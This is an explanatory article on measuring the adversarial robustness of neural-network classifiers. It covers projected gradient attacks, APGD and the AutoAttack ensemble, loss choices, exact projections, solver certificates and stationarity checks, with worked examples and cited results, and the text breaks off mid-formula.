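# Measuring the adversarial robustness of neural networks: tuned gradient attacks and solvers that certify their solutions

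## What an evaluation of adversarial robustness measures

Adversarial robustness is the ability of a machine-learning model to keep giving the right answer when someone makes small, deliberately chosen changes to its input. Most research concerns image classifiers, which are neural networks that assign a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A classifier can be right on nearly all ordinary test pictures and still fail on altered copies that look the same to a person. Researchers call such a copy an adversarial example and the change an adversarial perturbation.

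Evaluators search for perturbations of each test image that make a trained network fail. They treat this search as a constrained optimisation problem. Most of them run projected gradient attacks (PGD), which step along the gradient of a loss and move the image back into the permitted range after each step. An alternative, PWCF, uses a general-purpose constrained solver. Both kinds of method work on the same two problems.

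### Images, distances and losses

An image is a list $x$ of $n$ numbers between 0 and 1. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour photographs in ten classes, has 32 × 32 pixels and three colour channels, so $n = 3072$. The network $f$ turns the image into one score per class, $f^1(x), \dots, f^K(x)$, and predicts the class with the highest score. The true class is $y$, and $x' = x + \delta$ is the image after a perturbation $\delta$.

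Three distances are in common use for the size of $\delta$:

$$\|\delta\|_1 = \sum_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|.$$

The ℓ1 distance adds up the sizes of all the changes, ℓ2 is ordinary straight-line distance, and ℓ∞ is the size of the largest single change. An evaluator picks one of them and sets a budget ε, the largest distance allowed. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (Liang, Liang and colleagues, 2023) follows common practice for CIFAR-10, with budgets of 12 in ℓ1, 0.5 in ℓ2 and 0.03 in ℓ∞. The ℓ∞ budget lets every colour value change by up to about 8 of its 255 brightness steps. Liang, Liang and colleagues searched the literature for a rigorous reason for these conventional budgets and found none.

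Every entry of $x'$ must also lie between 0 and 1, so that the perturbed image is still an image. This is the valid-image constraint. A candidate $x'$ is feasible if it satisfies both this constraint and the budget.

To search with gradients, one needs a smooth or nearly smooth quantity that grows as the network gets closer to a mistake. The usual choices are the cross-entropy loss and the margin loss:

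$$\ell_{\mathrm{CE}}(x') = -\log p_y, \quad p_y = \frac{e^{f^y(x')}}{\sum_j e^{f^j(x')}}, \qquad\qquad \ell_{\mathrm{ML}}(x') = \max_{i \neq y} f^i(x') - f^y(x').$$

Cross-entropy converts the scores into probabilities and penalises a low probability for the true class. The margin loss is the highest wrong-class score minus the true-class score, so it is positive exactly when a wrong class has the highest score. A cross-entropy above $\ln K$ (about 2.3 for ten classes) also guarantees a mistake, because the true class then has a probability below $1/K$ and some other class must have a higher one. But mistakes also occur well below that value, so no cross-entropy threshold exactly separates mistakes from correct classifications.

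The two losses can rank perturbations differently. Suppose there are three classes and two feasible perturbations. Under the first, the network gives the true class probability 0.40 and the other two 0.30 each, so it still classifies the input correctly, with a cross-entropy of 0.92. Under the second, it gives the true class 0.45 and a single rival 0.55, so it misclassifies the input, but the cross-entropy is lower, at 0.80. A perfect maximiser of cross-entropy would return the first perturbation and miss the adversarial example. This cannot happen with the margin loss, because its global maximum is positive whenever an adversarial example exists, as Croce and Hein (2020) point out in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*.

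### The max-loss and min-radius problems

The max-loss problem fixes the budget and asks for the most damaging perturbation within it:

$$\max_{x'} \; \ell(x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x') \le \varepsilon, \quad x' \in [0,1]^n,$$

where $\ell$ is one of the losses and $d$ one of the distances. The min-radius problem drops the budget and asks for the smallest perturbation that brings a wrong class level with the true one:

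$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{i \ne y} f^i(x') \ge f^y(x'), \quad x' \in [0,1]^n.$$

Solving the max-loss problem with the margin loss for every test image gives the robust accuracy at budget ε, the share of images whose maximum loss is below zero. At ε = 0, this is the ordinary accuracy, which papers call clean accuracy. Solving the min-radius problem gives an image's robustness radius $r(x)$, the distance from the image to the nearest input that the network classifies differently. An image that the network already misclassifies counts as having radius 0.

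The measures fit together simply. A harmful perturbation exists within the budget exactly when the radius is no larger than the budget, so

$$\text{robust accuracy at } \varepsilon \;=\; \text{share of test images with } r(x) > \varepsilon.$$

The full set of radii therefore determines the robust accuracy at every budget ε. A single robust accuracy is one point on the curve of accuracy against ε, and it can mislead because the more robust of two networks at one ε can be the less robust at another. In *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020) attacked several CIFAR-10 networks at three ℓ∞ budgets. At 1/255, a network trained on attacked images had a robust error of 38%, and a network trained against a provable worst-case loss had 43%. At 8/255 the order reversed, with errors of 92% for the first and 73% for the second.

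Liang and colleagues conclude that the radius is the better measure because it needs no preset budget and avoids an ambiguity in the max-loss problem. In that problem, a budget far above the radius can leave infinitely many equally bad perturbations, and different solvers then find different ones. All true solutions of the min-radius problem have the same radius. This is a good argument for the radius as defined, but a weaker one for a computed radius, since a solver that returns a poor solution will report a value that is too large.

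### A classifier with an exact answer

One can solve both problems by hand for a linear classifier with two classes and an input of two numbers. Let the true-class score minus the other score be $w \cdot x + b$, with weights $w = (3, 4)$, and let this margin be 0.6 at the input $x$. We ignore the valid-image constraint. A perturbation $\delta$ changes the margin by $w \cdot \delta = 3\delta_1 + 4\delta_2$, so the prediction begins to change when $w \cdot \delta = -0.6$.

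How small can $\delta$ be? Hölder's inequality gives $|w \cdot \delta| \le \|w\|_q \|\delta\|_p$, where $\|\cdot\|_q$ is the dual norm, the one with $1/p + 1/q = 1$. Some $\delta$ always attains equality, and therefore

$$r = \frac{0.6}{\|w\|_q}.$$

The ℓ2 norm is its own dual, and $\|w\|_2 = \sqrt{9 + 16} = 5$, so the ℓ2 radius is 0.6/5 = 0.12. The perturbation that attains it is $(-0.072, -0.096)$, which points in the opposite direction to $w$. The dual of ℓ∞ is ℓ1, and $\|w\|_1 = 7$, so the ℓ∞ radius is 0.6/7 ≈ 0.086, attained by lowering both numbers by that amount. The dual of ℓ1 is ℓ∞, and $\|w\|_\infty = 4$, so the ℓ1 radius is 0.6/4 = 0.15, attained by lowering only the second number, which has the larger weight.

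The max-loss problem gives the same information by fixing a budget ε and maximizing the margin loss within it. The loss can rise from −0.6 to at most $-0.6 + \varepsilon \|w\|_q$. At ε = 0.1 this maximum is −0.1 in ℓ2 and +0.1 in ℓ∞, so the input is robust in ℓ2 but not in ℓ∞.

The formula is standard. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* (Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein, 2018) states it for any number of classes, taking the minimum over the wrong ones. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theory of deep learning, describes the radius of a linear classifier as a normalised margin. Restoring the valid-image constraint can raise the radius but cannot lower it, and the problem remains easy for a linear classifier.

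### Why a deep network has no such formula

Most image networks use the ReLU function, $\max(0, t)$, which passes positive values through (the unit is on) and replaces negative ones with zero (the unit is off). As long as no unit switches between on and off, the network is a linear classifier and the formula above applies. When a unit switches, the weights $w$ change. These switches divide the input space into many flat-sided regions, each with its own linear formula. A network with $N$ units has up to $2^N$ on-off patterns.

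Croce and colleagues determined when the local formula gives the true radius. They compare an input's distance to the decision boundary, as computed by the formula, with its distance to the edge of the local region. If the decision boundary is closer, its distance is the true radius. If the region's edge is closer, the prediction is guaranteed only up to that edge, and the nearest adversarial example may lie in any region beyond it. In normally trained networks, the regions are so small that this guarantee isn't useful.

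The difficulty is inherent to the problem, at least in the worst case. Marro and Lombardi (2023), in *Computational Asymmetries in Robust Classification*, proved that deciding whether a ReLU classifier has an adversarial example within a given distance is NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm for it stays fast as the problem grows. Proving that no adversarial example exists, the complementary problem, is coNP-complete. *Fractal Gadgets for Neural Networks* (2026) extends the hardness to networks only four units wide with a single input between 0 and 1, where it is coNP-complete to decide whether the output stays at or above ½ for every input.

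These theorems concern the hardest networks, and particular networks can be much easier to evaluate. Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, studied a digit classifier with 4,804 ReLU units and computed its exact robust accuracy. On average, only about 121 of the units could switch between active and inactive within the perturbation budget. For large networks, evaluators usually have to settle for an approximation, and then it matters whether the approximation is too high or too low.

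### Which way attacks and proofs err

A successful attack proves that the network can be fooled on an image, because anyone can check that the perturbed image is feasible and that the network gets it wrong. When an attack fails, there may be no adversarial perturbation to find, or the search may have started in the wrong place or stopped too soon. An evaluator who counts all such images as robust will count some that are not. The robust accuracy from an attack is therefore an upper bound on the true value, as Doldo, Everett and colleagues (2025) also explain in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent*, and a stronger attack can only lower it. The radius from an attack is also an upper bound, because the smallest adversarial perturbation found is at least as large as the smallest that exists.

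Proofs, unlike attacks, can underestimate robustness. A proof guarantees that no perturbation within the budget changes the prediction. To keep the calculation manageable, many methods use a simplified set of outputs that is larger than the real one, so they fail to prove that some robust images are robust. The share of images with a proof, which *Cascading Robustness Verification* (2026) calls verified robust accuracy, is therefore a lower bound on the share that are robust, and a loose method can make it far too low.

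Tjeng and colleagues could measure both errors because they had exact values. One of their networks, trained on the MNIST set of handwritten digits to resist an ℓ∞ budget of 0.4, had a clean accuracy of 73.87%. Its robust accuracy was 60.78% under a PGD attack, and an earlier proof method guaranteed at least 37.51%. The exact value was 51.02%, so the attack had missed adversarial examples for almost one in ten images. For a network of the same design trained and tested at a budget of 0.1, the attack gave 95.89% and the exact value was 95.62%, a negligible difference, but the attack's output alone could not have shown that its estimate was more accurate in this case.

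Marro and Lombardi found smaller errors for the radius. On small networks, a pool of seven attacks overestimated the true radius by between 2.04% and 4.65% on average. Their networks had to be small for the exact radius to be computable, so the result is encouraging for larger networks but not conclusive. However, when Croce and Hein re-tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack, a fixed ensemble of attacks that is now the standard test, 13 of them had a robust accuracy more than 10 percentage points below the published figure.

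### Stationary points and feasibility

If an attack may have stopped too soon, one would like a test of whether it had finished. Optimisation theory offers one, for functions that are smooth, meaning that they have a gradient everywhere and the gradient varies continuously. A point is stationary if no small allowed move improves the objective to first order. For the max-loss problem with any of the three distances above, a feasible point $x^*$ is stationary when

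$$\nabla \ell(x^*) \cdot (z - x^*) \le 0 \quad \text{for every feasible } z.$$

Suppose a walker wants to get as high as possible in a fenced field on a hillside. Away from the fence, the walker can stop only where the ground is level. At the fence, the ground may still be rising, provided that it rises straight through the fence, so that no step inside the field leads upward. Both kinds of stopping place are stationary points. The linear classifier above has only the second kind, because the gradient of its margin loss is $(-3, -4)$ everywhere. With an ℓ2 budget of 0.1, its stationary point is on the edge of the disc, where this gradient points directly outward. A position outside the fence is infeasible, however high it is, so a test of stationarity must be accompanied by a test of feasibility.

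An attack can also pass the test at a local maximum and still miss the global maximum. Doldo and colleagues mention that such a local maximum might lower the network's confidence in the true class without causing a mistake.

Neural networks often violate the smoothness assumption. The ReLU function has slope 0 to the left of zero and slope 1 to the right, so it has a corner, or kink, at zero, where it has no gradient. The ℓ1 and ℓ∞ distances also have kinks, as does the margin loss wherever two wrong classes tie for the highest score. The inequality above, as written, is undefined at a kink because it requires a gradient.

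### Two things called "certified"

PyGRANSO, the solver inside PWCF, returns its solution with an estimate of how close the solution is to a stationary point and the constraint violation, which is the amount by which the solution breaks the constraints. These two numbers make up a solver certificate. In work that proves robustness, "certificate" means something much stronger. Tjeng and colleagues use "certificate of robustness" for a proof that no allowed perturbation of an image causes a mistake, and *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reserves the term for guarantees that hold against any adversary within the constraints.

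A solver certificate describes only one candidate perturbation, unlike a proven bound, which covers every permitted one. Suppose a solver returns a feasible, stationary point where the margin loss is −0.1. For the two-class linear classifier, this would show that the input is robust at that budget, because every stationary point of the max-loss problem is a global maximum. For a deep network, an adversarial example could still exist elsewhere in the permitted set. If the margin loss at a feasible point is positive, the attack has succeeded whether or not the point is stationary.

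## Running and tuning a projected gradient attack

PGD works on the max-loss problem by alternating gradient steps with moves back into the feasible set. If $x_k$ is the image after $k$ steps, the next image is

$$x_{k+1} = P_S\big(x_k + \eta \, s(\nabla \ell(x_k))\big).$$

Here $S$ is the set of feasible images, $P_S$ is the projection onto $S$, which maps any point to the closest point of $S$ in straight-line distance, $\eta$ is the step size, and $s$ converts the gradient into a direction. The search starts at the original image or at a random feasible image near it and ends after a number of steps the evaluator sets in advance.

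Each step moves in the direction that would raise the loss most, for a change of a given size, if the loss were linear. This direction depends on the distance used to measure the change. In ℓ∞ it is the sign of the gradient, so every entry of the image moves by the full step size. In ℓ2 it is the gradient divided by its length. In ℓ1 the whole change goes to the single entry with the largest gradient.

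A grey image with two pixels, of brightness 0.2 and 0.95, illustrates the update. The ℓ∞ budget is 0.1, the step size is 0.05, and the gradient is positive in both pixels at every step. The budget allows the first pixel to range from 0.1 to 0.3. It would allow the second to range from 0.85 to 1.05, but valid pixel values can't exceed 1, so the range stops there.

| Step | After the gradient step | After the projection |
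|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.25, 1.00) | (0.25, 1.00) |
| 2 | (0.30, 1.05) | (0.30, 1.00) |
| 3 | (0.35, 1.05) | (0.30, 1.00) |

The second pixel reaches its limit after one step and the first after two. The third step changes nothing, nor would further steps as long as the gradient stays positive. The point (0.30, 1.00) is stationary because the loss rises only towards images outside the feasible set. With a step size of 0.01, three steps would have ended at (0.23, 0.98), short of this corner.

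### Projecting onto the budget and the image box

In ℓ∞ every pixel has its own permitted interval, so the projection simply clips each change $\delta_i$ to

$$\max(-\varepsilon, -x_i) \;\le\; \delta_i \;\le\; \min(\varepsilon, \, 1 - x_i).$$

The other two distances link the pixels, because a larger change in one leaves less of the budget for the rest. Let $w_i$ be the change that the gradient step proposes for pixel $i$, measured from the original image, and let $r_i$ be the room that the pixel has in that direction before it reaches 0 or 1. The exact projection keeps the sign of each $w_i$ and sets its size to

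$$\text{ℓ2:}\;\; |\delta_i| = \min\!\Big(\frac{|w_i|}{1+\lambda}, \, r_i\Big), \qquad\qquad \text{ℓ1:}\;\; |\delta_i| = \max\big(0, \, \min(|w_i| - \lambda, \, r_i)\big).$$

All pixels share the same $\lambda$, which is zero if the clipped change already fits the budget and is otherwise set so that the change uses exactly the full budget. The ℓ2 projection therefore shrinks all the changes by the same factor, while the ℓ1 projection reduces their sizes by the same amount, which sets small changes to zero. *Mind the Box* (Croce and Hein, 2021) derived an algorithm for the ℓ1 case that spends most of its time sorting the entries, so it takes hardly longer than projecting onto the ℓ1 ball alone.

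A common shortcut is to apply two simpler projections in sequence, one onto the ball of radius ε around the original image and one onto the box of valid images. Suppose a gradient step would change the two pixels above by (0.12, 0.16), and the budget ε is 0.1 in whichever distance the evaluator uses. The second pixel can increase by only 0.05 before it leaves the valid range.

| Distance | Exact projection | Ball, then box | Box, then ball |
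|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | (0.100, 0.050) | (0.100, 0.050) | (0.100, 0.050) |
| ℓ2 | (0.087, 0.050) | (0.060, 0.050) | (0.092, 0.038) |
| ℓ1 | (0.050, 0.050) | (0.030, 0.050) | (0.085, 0.015) |

For the ℓ∞ norm, Liang and colleagues prove that the shortcut is exact whichever constraint is applied first. Each constraint limits a pixel's change to an interval containing zero, and clipping to one interval and then the other gives the same result as clipping to their overlap.

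In ℓ2, clipping to the box and scaling the change to fit the budget, one after the other, always gives a feasible image, but usually not the closest one. The image is feasible because clipping never enlarges the change, so it cannot break the budget, and scaling the change down cannot push a pixel out of the box. Liang and colleagues observed that clipping first gives a much better approximation, and AutoAttack's version of PGD uses that order.

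The shortcut does more harm in ℓ1. Earlier ℓ1 attacks projected onto the ball and then clipped to the box, which in the example leaves a total change of 0.08 out of an allowed 0.1. The ball projection assigns part of the budget to a change that the box then cuts off, and that part is never reassigned to the other pixel. This happens constantly with real images, because the usual ℓ1 budget of 12 is large and ℓ1 attacks concentrate it on few entries. Croce and Hein simulated such steps on random images. When a step changed fewer than 50 entries, the exact projection landed on the edge of the ball, while the shortcut landed far inside it. An attack that uses the shortcut can therefore hardly reach some parts of the feasible set near its edges, where the highest losses probably lie. In their tests on two CIFAR-10 networks, switching to the exact projection strengthened nearly every ℓ1 attack.

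The box also changes the best direction for an ℓ1 step. No pixel can change by 12, so the steepest feasible step pushes entries to 0 or 1 in order of gradient size until the total change reaches 12. For random images of about CIFAR-10's size, this changes about 25 entries on average. Changing so few at a time would be slow, so the ℓ1 attack in *Mind the Box* starts by changing a fifth of all entries and changes fewer as it proceeds. It also takes the first 60% of its steps in larger balls, of radius 3ε and then 2ε, to find a good starting point. On one network trained for ℓ2 robustness, it reduced robust accuracy to 37.1%, compared with 48.8% for SLIDE, an earlier ℓ1 version of PGD with the same 100 iterations. Both the projection and the new step rule contribute to that gap.

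### Which loss to climb

Cross-entropy is the traditional choice, and its weakness shows in its gradient:

$$\nabla \ell_{\mathrm{CE}} = \sum_{i \ne y} p_i \, \big(\nabla f^i - \nabla f^y\big).$$

Each wrong class contributes to the gradient of the cross-entropy loss in proportion to its probability $p_i$. If a network gives the true class a score of 5 and two others scores of 3 and 1, multiplying all the scores by 10 changes no prediction, but it lowers the probability of the second-highest class from about 12% to about two billionths. An ℓ∞ attack uses only the sign of the gradient, so a small gradient is harmless until the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. This is one form of gradient masking, in which a network appears robust because its gradients are useless to an attacker.

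The margin loss avoids the probabilities. It still depends on the scale of the scores, however, going from −2 to −20 in this example, so Croce and Hein warn that an extreme rescaling could in principle defeat it too. They proposed dividing it by another difference of scores. If $f^{(1)} \ge f^{(2)} \ge f^{(3)}$ are the three highest scores, the difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) loss is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{DLR}}(x') = \frac{\max_{i \ne y} f^i(x') - f^y(x')}{f^{(1)}(x') - f^{(3)}(x')}.$$

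For scores of 5, 3 and 1, the loss is −2/4 = −0.5. Multiplying these scores by 10 gives −20/40, which is the same value, and adding a constant to every score does not change the loss either. The loss is between −1 and 0 when the network classifies the input correctly and positive when it does not.

Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 networks trained for ℓ∞ robustness, using two attacks. One was PGD with momentum (which carries part of the previous step into the next) at a step size of ε/4, the fixed setting that most often did best. The other was APGD, their own version of PGD, which sets the step size automatically. A lower average robust accuracy means a stronger attack.

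| Attack | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD with momentum, step ε/4 | 54.84% | 50.42% | 50.47% |
| APGD | 54.00% | 49.46% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with another loss lowered the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points, while replacing a well-chosen fixed step with APGD lowered it by only 0.8 to 1.9. The loss therefore mattered more than the step rule for these networks. The margin and DLR losses have similar averages, but on individual networks the margin loss was up to 21 points worse than DLR and never more than 5 points better. The choice of loss made little difference in ℓ2. Cross-entropy remains useful for networks with random components, where it gave the best results.

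### Step size, iterations and restarts

If the step size is too large, the search jumps between distant edges of the allowed set, and if it is too small, the search may not reach the edge. Rajhans and Khawarev (2026) encountered the second problem in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, where PGD was weaker than the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step of size ε in the direction of the gradient's sign. PGD should normally be stronger because it can correct its course.

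Their classifier was a small ReLU network that detects network attacks in UNSW-NB15, a dataset of traffic records. They rescaled every feature to a standard deviation of 1 and used ten ℓ∞ budgets from 0 to 0.30. Their robustness index is the average accuracy over this range, so a lower index again means a stronger attack. The conventional step size was 0.01, and PGD always took ten steps. The middle column below is ten times the step size, which is the furthest a feature could move without projection.

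| Attack | Furthest reach | Robustness index |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM | the full budget | 0.713 |
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.674 |

The large budgets are a more likely reason that PGD did poorly with small steps than clipping at small budgets, the reason Rajhans and Khawarev give. Ten steps of 0.01 cover at most 0.10, so at six of the ten budgets PGD could not move as far as FGSM did in one step. The table fits this explanation, since PGD beat FGSM only with the two step sizes whose total reach exceeded the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarev say that clipping keeps PGD from reaching the edge, but clipping puts an overshooting value exactly on the edge, as the two-pixel example showed. The same arithmetic applies to images, although the paper calls the effect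 specific to normalised tabular data. All the figures come from one trained network and one random seed, but the trend is regular enough that chance is unlikely to explain it.

The proposed remedy sets the step size to the budget ε divided by the number of steps. This is better than a fixed step of 0.01, but a feature reaches the edge of the budget only if its gradient never changes sign. With a larger step, such as the ε/4 that did well on images, a feature can still reach the edge after its gradient changes sign.

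More iterations do not make up for a poor step size. Croce and Hein ran PGD with momentum for 1,000 iterations at seven step sizes, from 2ε down to ε/100, on networks for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The loss levelled off after a few iterations except with extremely small steps, which did not lead to a higher final loss. The number of iterations is therefore a poor indicator of an attack's strength, and a flat loss curve does not mean the search has found the best point.

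Random restarts reduce the attack's dependence on its starting point. The evaluator runs the attack from several random feasible images and counts the network as fooled if any run succeeds. Restarts can be a better use of computing time than a longer run. For B&B, another ℓ1 attack, Croce and Hein got much better results from ten runs of 100 iterations than from the default single run of 1,000.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

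An untargeted attack accepts any wrong class. With the margin loss, it pushes the input toward whichever wrong class currently scores highest, even if another would be easier to reach within the budget. A targeted attack fixes one wrong class $t$ and raises $f^t - f^y$, or a scaled version of it. The evaluator repeats the targeted attack for several classes and keeps any success.

Croce and Hein compared five random restarts of the untargeted DLR attack with a targeted version run once against each of the nine highest-scoring wrong classes. On CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (a similar set with 100 classes) and ImageNet (a much larger collection of photographs), the targeted attack gave the lower robust accuracy in 35 of 36 cases. The difference was often two or three percentage points, but on one network the targeted attack lowered robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%. Nine runs use more computation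 than five, which explains some of the advantage but is unlikely to explain a twelve-point difference. On MNIST, the untargeted attack was usually stronger.

### How APGD sets its step size

APGD automatically sets the step size, which Rajhans and Khawarev had trouble choosing. The user supplies only the number of iterations $N$. The method starts with large steps to explore the allowed set and shortens them when progress slows.

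The first step size is 2ε, which in ℓ∞ is the full width of the allowed interval for a pixel. Each iteration computes an ordinary PGD step $z$ and then combines it with the previous movement:

$$x_{k+1} = P_S\big(x_k + 0.75\,(z - x_k) + 0.25\,(x_k - x_{k-1})\big).$$

APGD reviews its progress at checkpoints. The first comes after 22% of the iterations, and each later interval is 3 percentage points shorter than the one before, down to a minimum of 6. With $N = 100$, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. At each one, APGD halves the step size if either of two conditions holds:

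1. Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
2. The best loss found so far has not improved since the last checkpoint, and the step size did not change there.

At iteration 41, for instance, the first condition applies if fewer than 15 of the last 19 steps raised the loss. The second condition detects a search that raises the loss in most steps but loses those gains in the others, so that it never exceeds its earlier maximum. Whenever APGD halves the step size, it also restarts from the point with the highest loss so far, because shorter steps are most useful near the best candidate. When the search ends, APGD outputs the point with the highest loss, which may not be the last one.

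Eight checkpoints allow at most eight halvings, so the step size can fall from 2ε to ε/128. The rule does not test for stationarity, and APGD stops after $N$ iterations even if the loss is still rising.

Croce and Hein used the same 43 networks to compare APGD with six versions of PGD, which used three step sizes, each with and without momentum. APGD beat the best of the six on 32 networks with cross-entropy, 37 with the margin loss and 35 with DLR. This was a demanding comparison, because an evaluator would have to run all six versions to find the best one. Most of the exceptions were networks with masked gradients, on which a constant step of 2ε worked best. APGD is parameter-free only for its user. Its designers chose the 75% threshold, the checkpoints and the momentum, and kept the same values for every network they tested.

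### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack combines two versions of APGD with two attacks of other kinds. It counts an image as fooled if any of the four succeeds.

| Attack | What it does | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
| APGD, cross-entropy | untargeted search within the budget | 100 iterations |
| APGD, targeted DLR | search within the budget for each of 9 wrong classes | 900 iterations |
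| FAB, targeted | search for the smallest perturbation for each of 9 wrong classes | 900 iterations |
| Square Attack | random search within the budget, without gradients | 5,000 queries |

FAB, the fast adaptive boundary attack, works on the min-radius problem. It replaces the complicated boundary between two classes of a deep network with a flat one. At the current image $x_k$, it approximates the boundary between the true class $y$ and a target $t$ by the points $z$ that satisfy

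$$f^t(x_k) - f^y(x_k) + \big(\nabla f^t(x_k) - \nabla f^y(x_k)\big) \cdot (z - x_k) = 0.$$

Finding the nearest point that lies both on this flat surface and in the image box is easy in ℓ1, ℓ2 and ℓ∞. For a linear classifier, the approximation is exact and this is the problem that the radius formula solves. For a deep network, the approximation holds only near $x_k$, so FAB computes a new one at each iteration. The untargeted version then needs the gradients of all the class scores, which takes too much computation with the many classes of ImageNet, while the targeted version needs only two gradients.

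Square Attack uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image and keeps those that raise the loss. It needs only the class scores, so it also works on models that have no useful gradient. One example is XGBoost, a widely used method that adds up many decision trees, so its output is constant over whole regions of the input. Rajhans and Khawarev attacked an XGBoost classifier of phishing addresses that was 98.1% accurate. ZOO, which estimates gradients from small changes to each feature, left a robustness index of 0.980, while Square Attack lowered it to 0.362.

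Square Attack is usually the weakest of the four on ordinary image networks and is included for variety. Croce and Hein measured the largest gap between each attack and the best of the four on any network. It was 89 points for APGD with cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack, 59 for FAB and less than 12 for APGD with targeted DLR. On one CIFAR-10 network with 79.28% clean accuracy, FAB found no adversarial examples. Targeted APGD lowered accuracy to 32.34%, Square Attack to 20.44% and the ensemble to 18.50%. Even attacks of similar strength can succeed on different images. On another network, the best single attack left a robust accuracy of 31.19% and the ensemble 29.35%.

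AutoAttack gave a lower robust accuracy than the published figure for 48 of 49 networks without random components. For the remaining network, AutoAttack's figure was 0.03 percentage points higher. The original evaluation of that network had used a variant of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 iterations, or 36,000 gradient steps per image, compared with 1,900 gradient iterations and 5,000 queries for AutoAttack.

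### RobustBench and networks with random components

RobustBench is a public leaderboard of robust image classifiers. When Liang and colleagues described it in 2023, it ranked models only for ℓ∞ and ℓ2 perturbations. According to *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (Habibi, Ziu and colleagues, 2026), researchers commonly test CIFAR classifiers with standard AutoAttack and report the result on RobustBench. This practice applies to deterministic classifiers, which always give the same output for the same image.

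A classifier with random components needs a different test, because a gradient computed in one run may point the wrong way in the next. The randomised version of AutoAttack uses expectation over transformation, which averages the gradients from several runs of the network on the same image. Croce and Hein averaged 20 gradients per step and had Square Attack accept a change only if it helped on average over 20 runs. They left out FAB because its solutions lie so close to the decision boundary that a slight random variation can undo them. With these changes, they measured a robust accuracy of 26.3% for one randomised defence, compared with the published 52.8%.

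Habibi and colleagues tested a classifier that starts each run from a random internal state. They report a robust accuracy of 76.63% on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, using the randomised version of the attack ensemble with 20 gradients per step. They quote RobustBench figures only as context, because those come from the standard version. They also ran PGD with five restarts and 10 to 100 steps, Square Attack on its own, and a transfer attack, which uses perturbations computed on another network. So even in 2026, they did not consider the ensemble's score sufficient by itself for an unusual kind of network.

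### The case for tuned attacks

Evaluators can check a successful attack with a single run of the network, however the attack found the image and whether or not its step size was sensible. APGD was also the fastest attack in the ensemble, and each of its iterations takes one run of the network and one gradient computation. Evaluators can therefore test all 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, with restarts and several targets for each.

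Fixed settings also make results comparable. If every research group tuned its own PGD, a high robust accuracy could come from a robust network or a poorly tuned attack. In 2019, Carlini and colleagues published guidelines for evaluating defences, but Croce and Hein found that even papers that tried to follow them could evaluate their defences poorly. They attributed this to the lack of a protocol that works without tuning for each new defence.

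Attacks can instead be adapted to one particular defence. Adaptive attacks may use a different loss, average over a defence's randomness or avoid gradients that the defence has made useless. The gradient averaging in the randomised version of AutoAttack began as such an adaptation. This flexibility is probably the best reason to keep hand-tuned attacks, but it makes defences harder to compare because they are tested against different attacks. Croce and Hein accordingly present AutoAttack as a minimal test for new defences and do not claim that it is the strongest possible attack.

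A fixed test can also be less effective against networks trained on an attack it contains. In *Mind the Box*, Croce and Hein trained a network on images from their ℓ1 version of APGD, then measured a robust accuracy of 60.3% with an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack that includes the same method. Five other attacks together lowered it to 59.7%, although on most networks in the study the AutoAttack ensemble did at least as well as those five. Croce and Hein suspect slight overfitting to the attack used in training. The difference is only 0.6 points on one network, but an evaluator can check for this effect with little extra work by adding an attack that was not used in training.

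## Telling whether a gradient attack has stopped too early

APGD and FAB stop after a preset number of iterations, regardless of what they have found. Liang and colleagues tested whether AutoAttack's default limit of 100 iterations per run is high enough. They ran APGD on the max-loss problem and FAB on the min-radius problem for 88 images from CIFAR-10 and 85 from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They raised the limit to 500 iterations for CIFAR-10 and 1,000 for ImageNet-100, and recorded the iteration at which each attack found its best value. That iteration varied from image to image and often came after the default limit. They add that even the raised limits can be too low.

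For APGD, the step-size rule probably explains part of this result. APGD spaces its checkpoints in proportion to the iteration limit, so with a limit of 500 it cannot halve its step size before iteration 110. At iteration 100 it is still taking its largest steps, so its best point will come later. A run with a limit of 100 shortens its steps much sooner and may end at a similar value. The FAB results are better evidence because FAB's steps do not depend on the limit.

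A better loss value also doesn't always mean another misclassified image. If the margin loss rises from −3.0 at iteration 100 to −2.5 at iteration 400, the network still classifies the image correctly, and if it rises from 0.5 to 2.0, the network had already misclassified the image by iteration 100. Extra iterations lower the robust accuracy only when they raise the loss from below zero to above it, and Liang and colleagues' histograms do not show how often that happened. In the min-radius problem, FAB lowers the estimated radius itself, so every improvement changes the result, though a late one may be tiny.

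### A stationarity check for PGD

An evaluator can also measure how far the last point of a run is from being stationary. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, introduced a measure for this, the First-Order Stationary Condition (FOSC). Let $x^0$ be the original image, $x^k$ the image after $k$ steps and $g$ the gradient of the loss at $x^k$. For an ℓ∞ budget ε, the FOSC value is

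$$c(x^k) = \max_{\|z - x^0\|_\infty \le \varepsilon} \; g \cdot (z - x^k).$$

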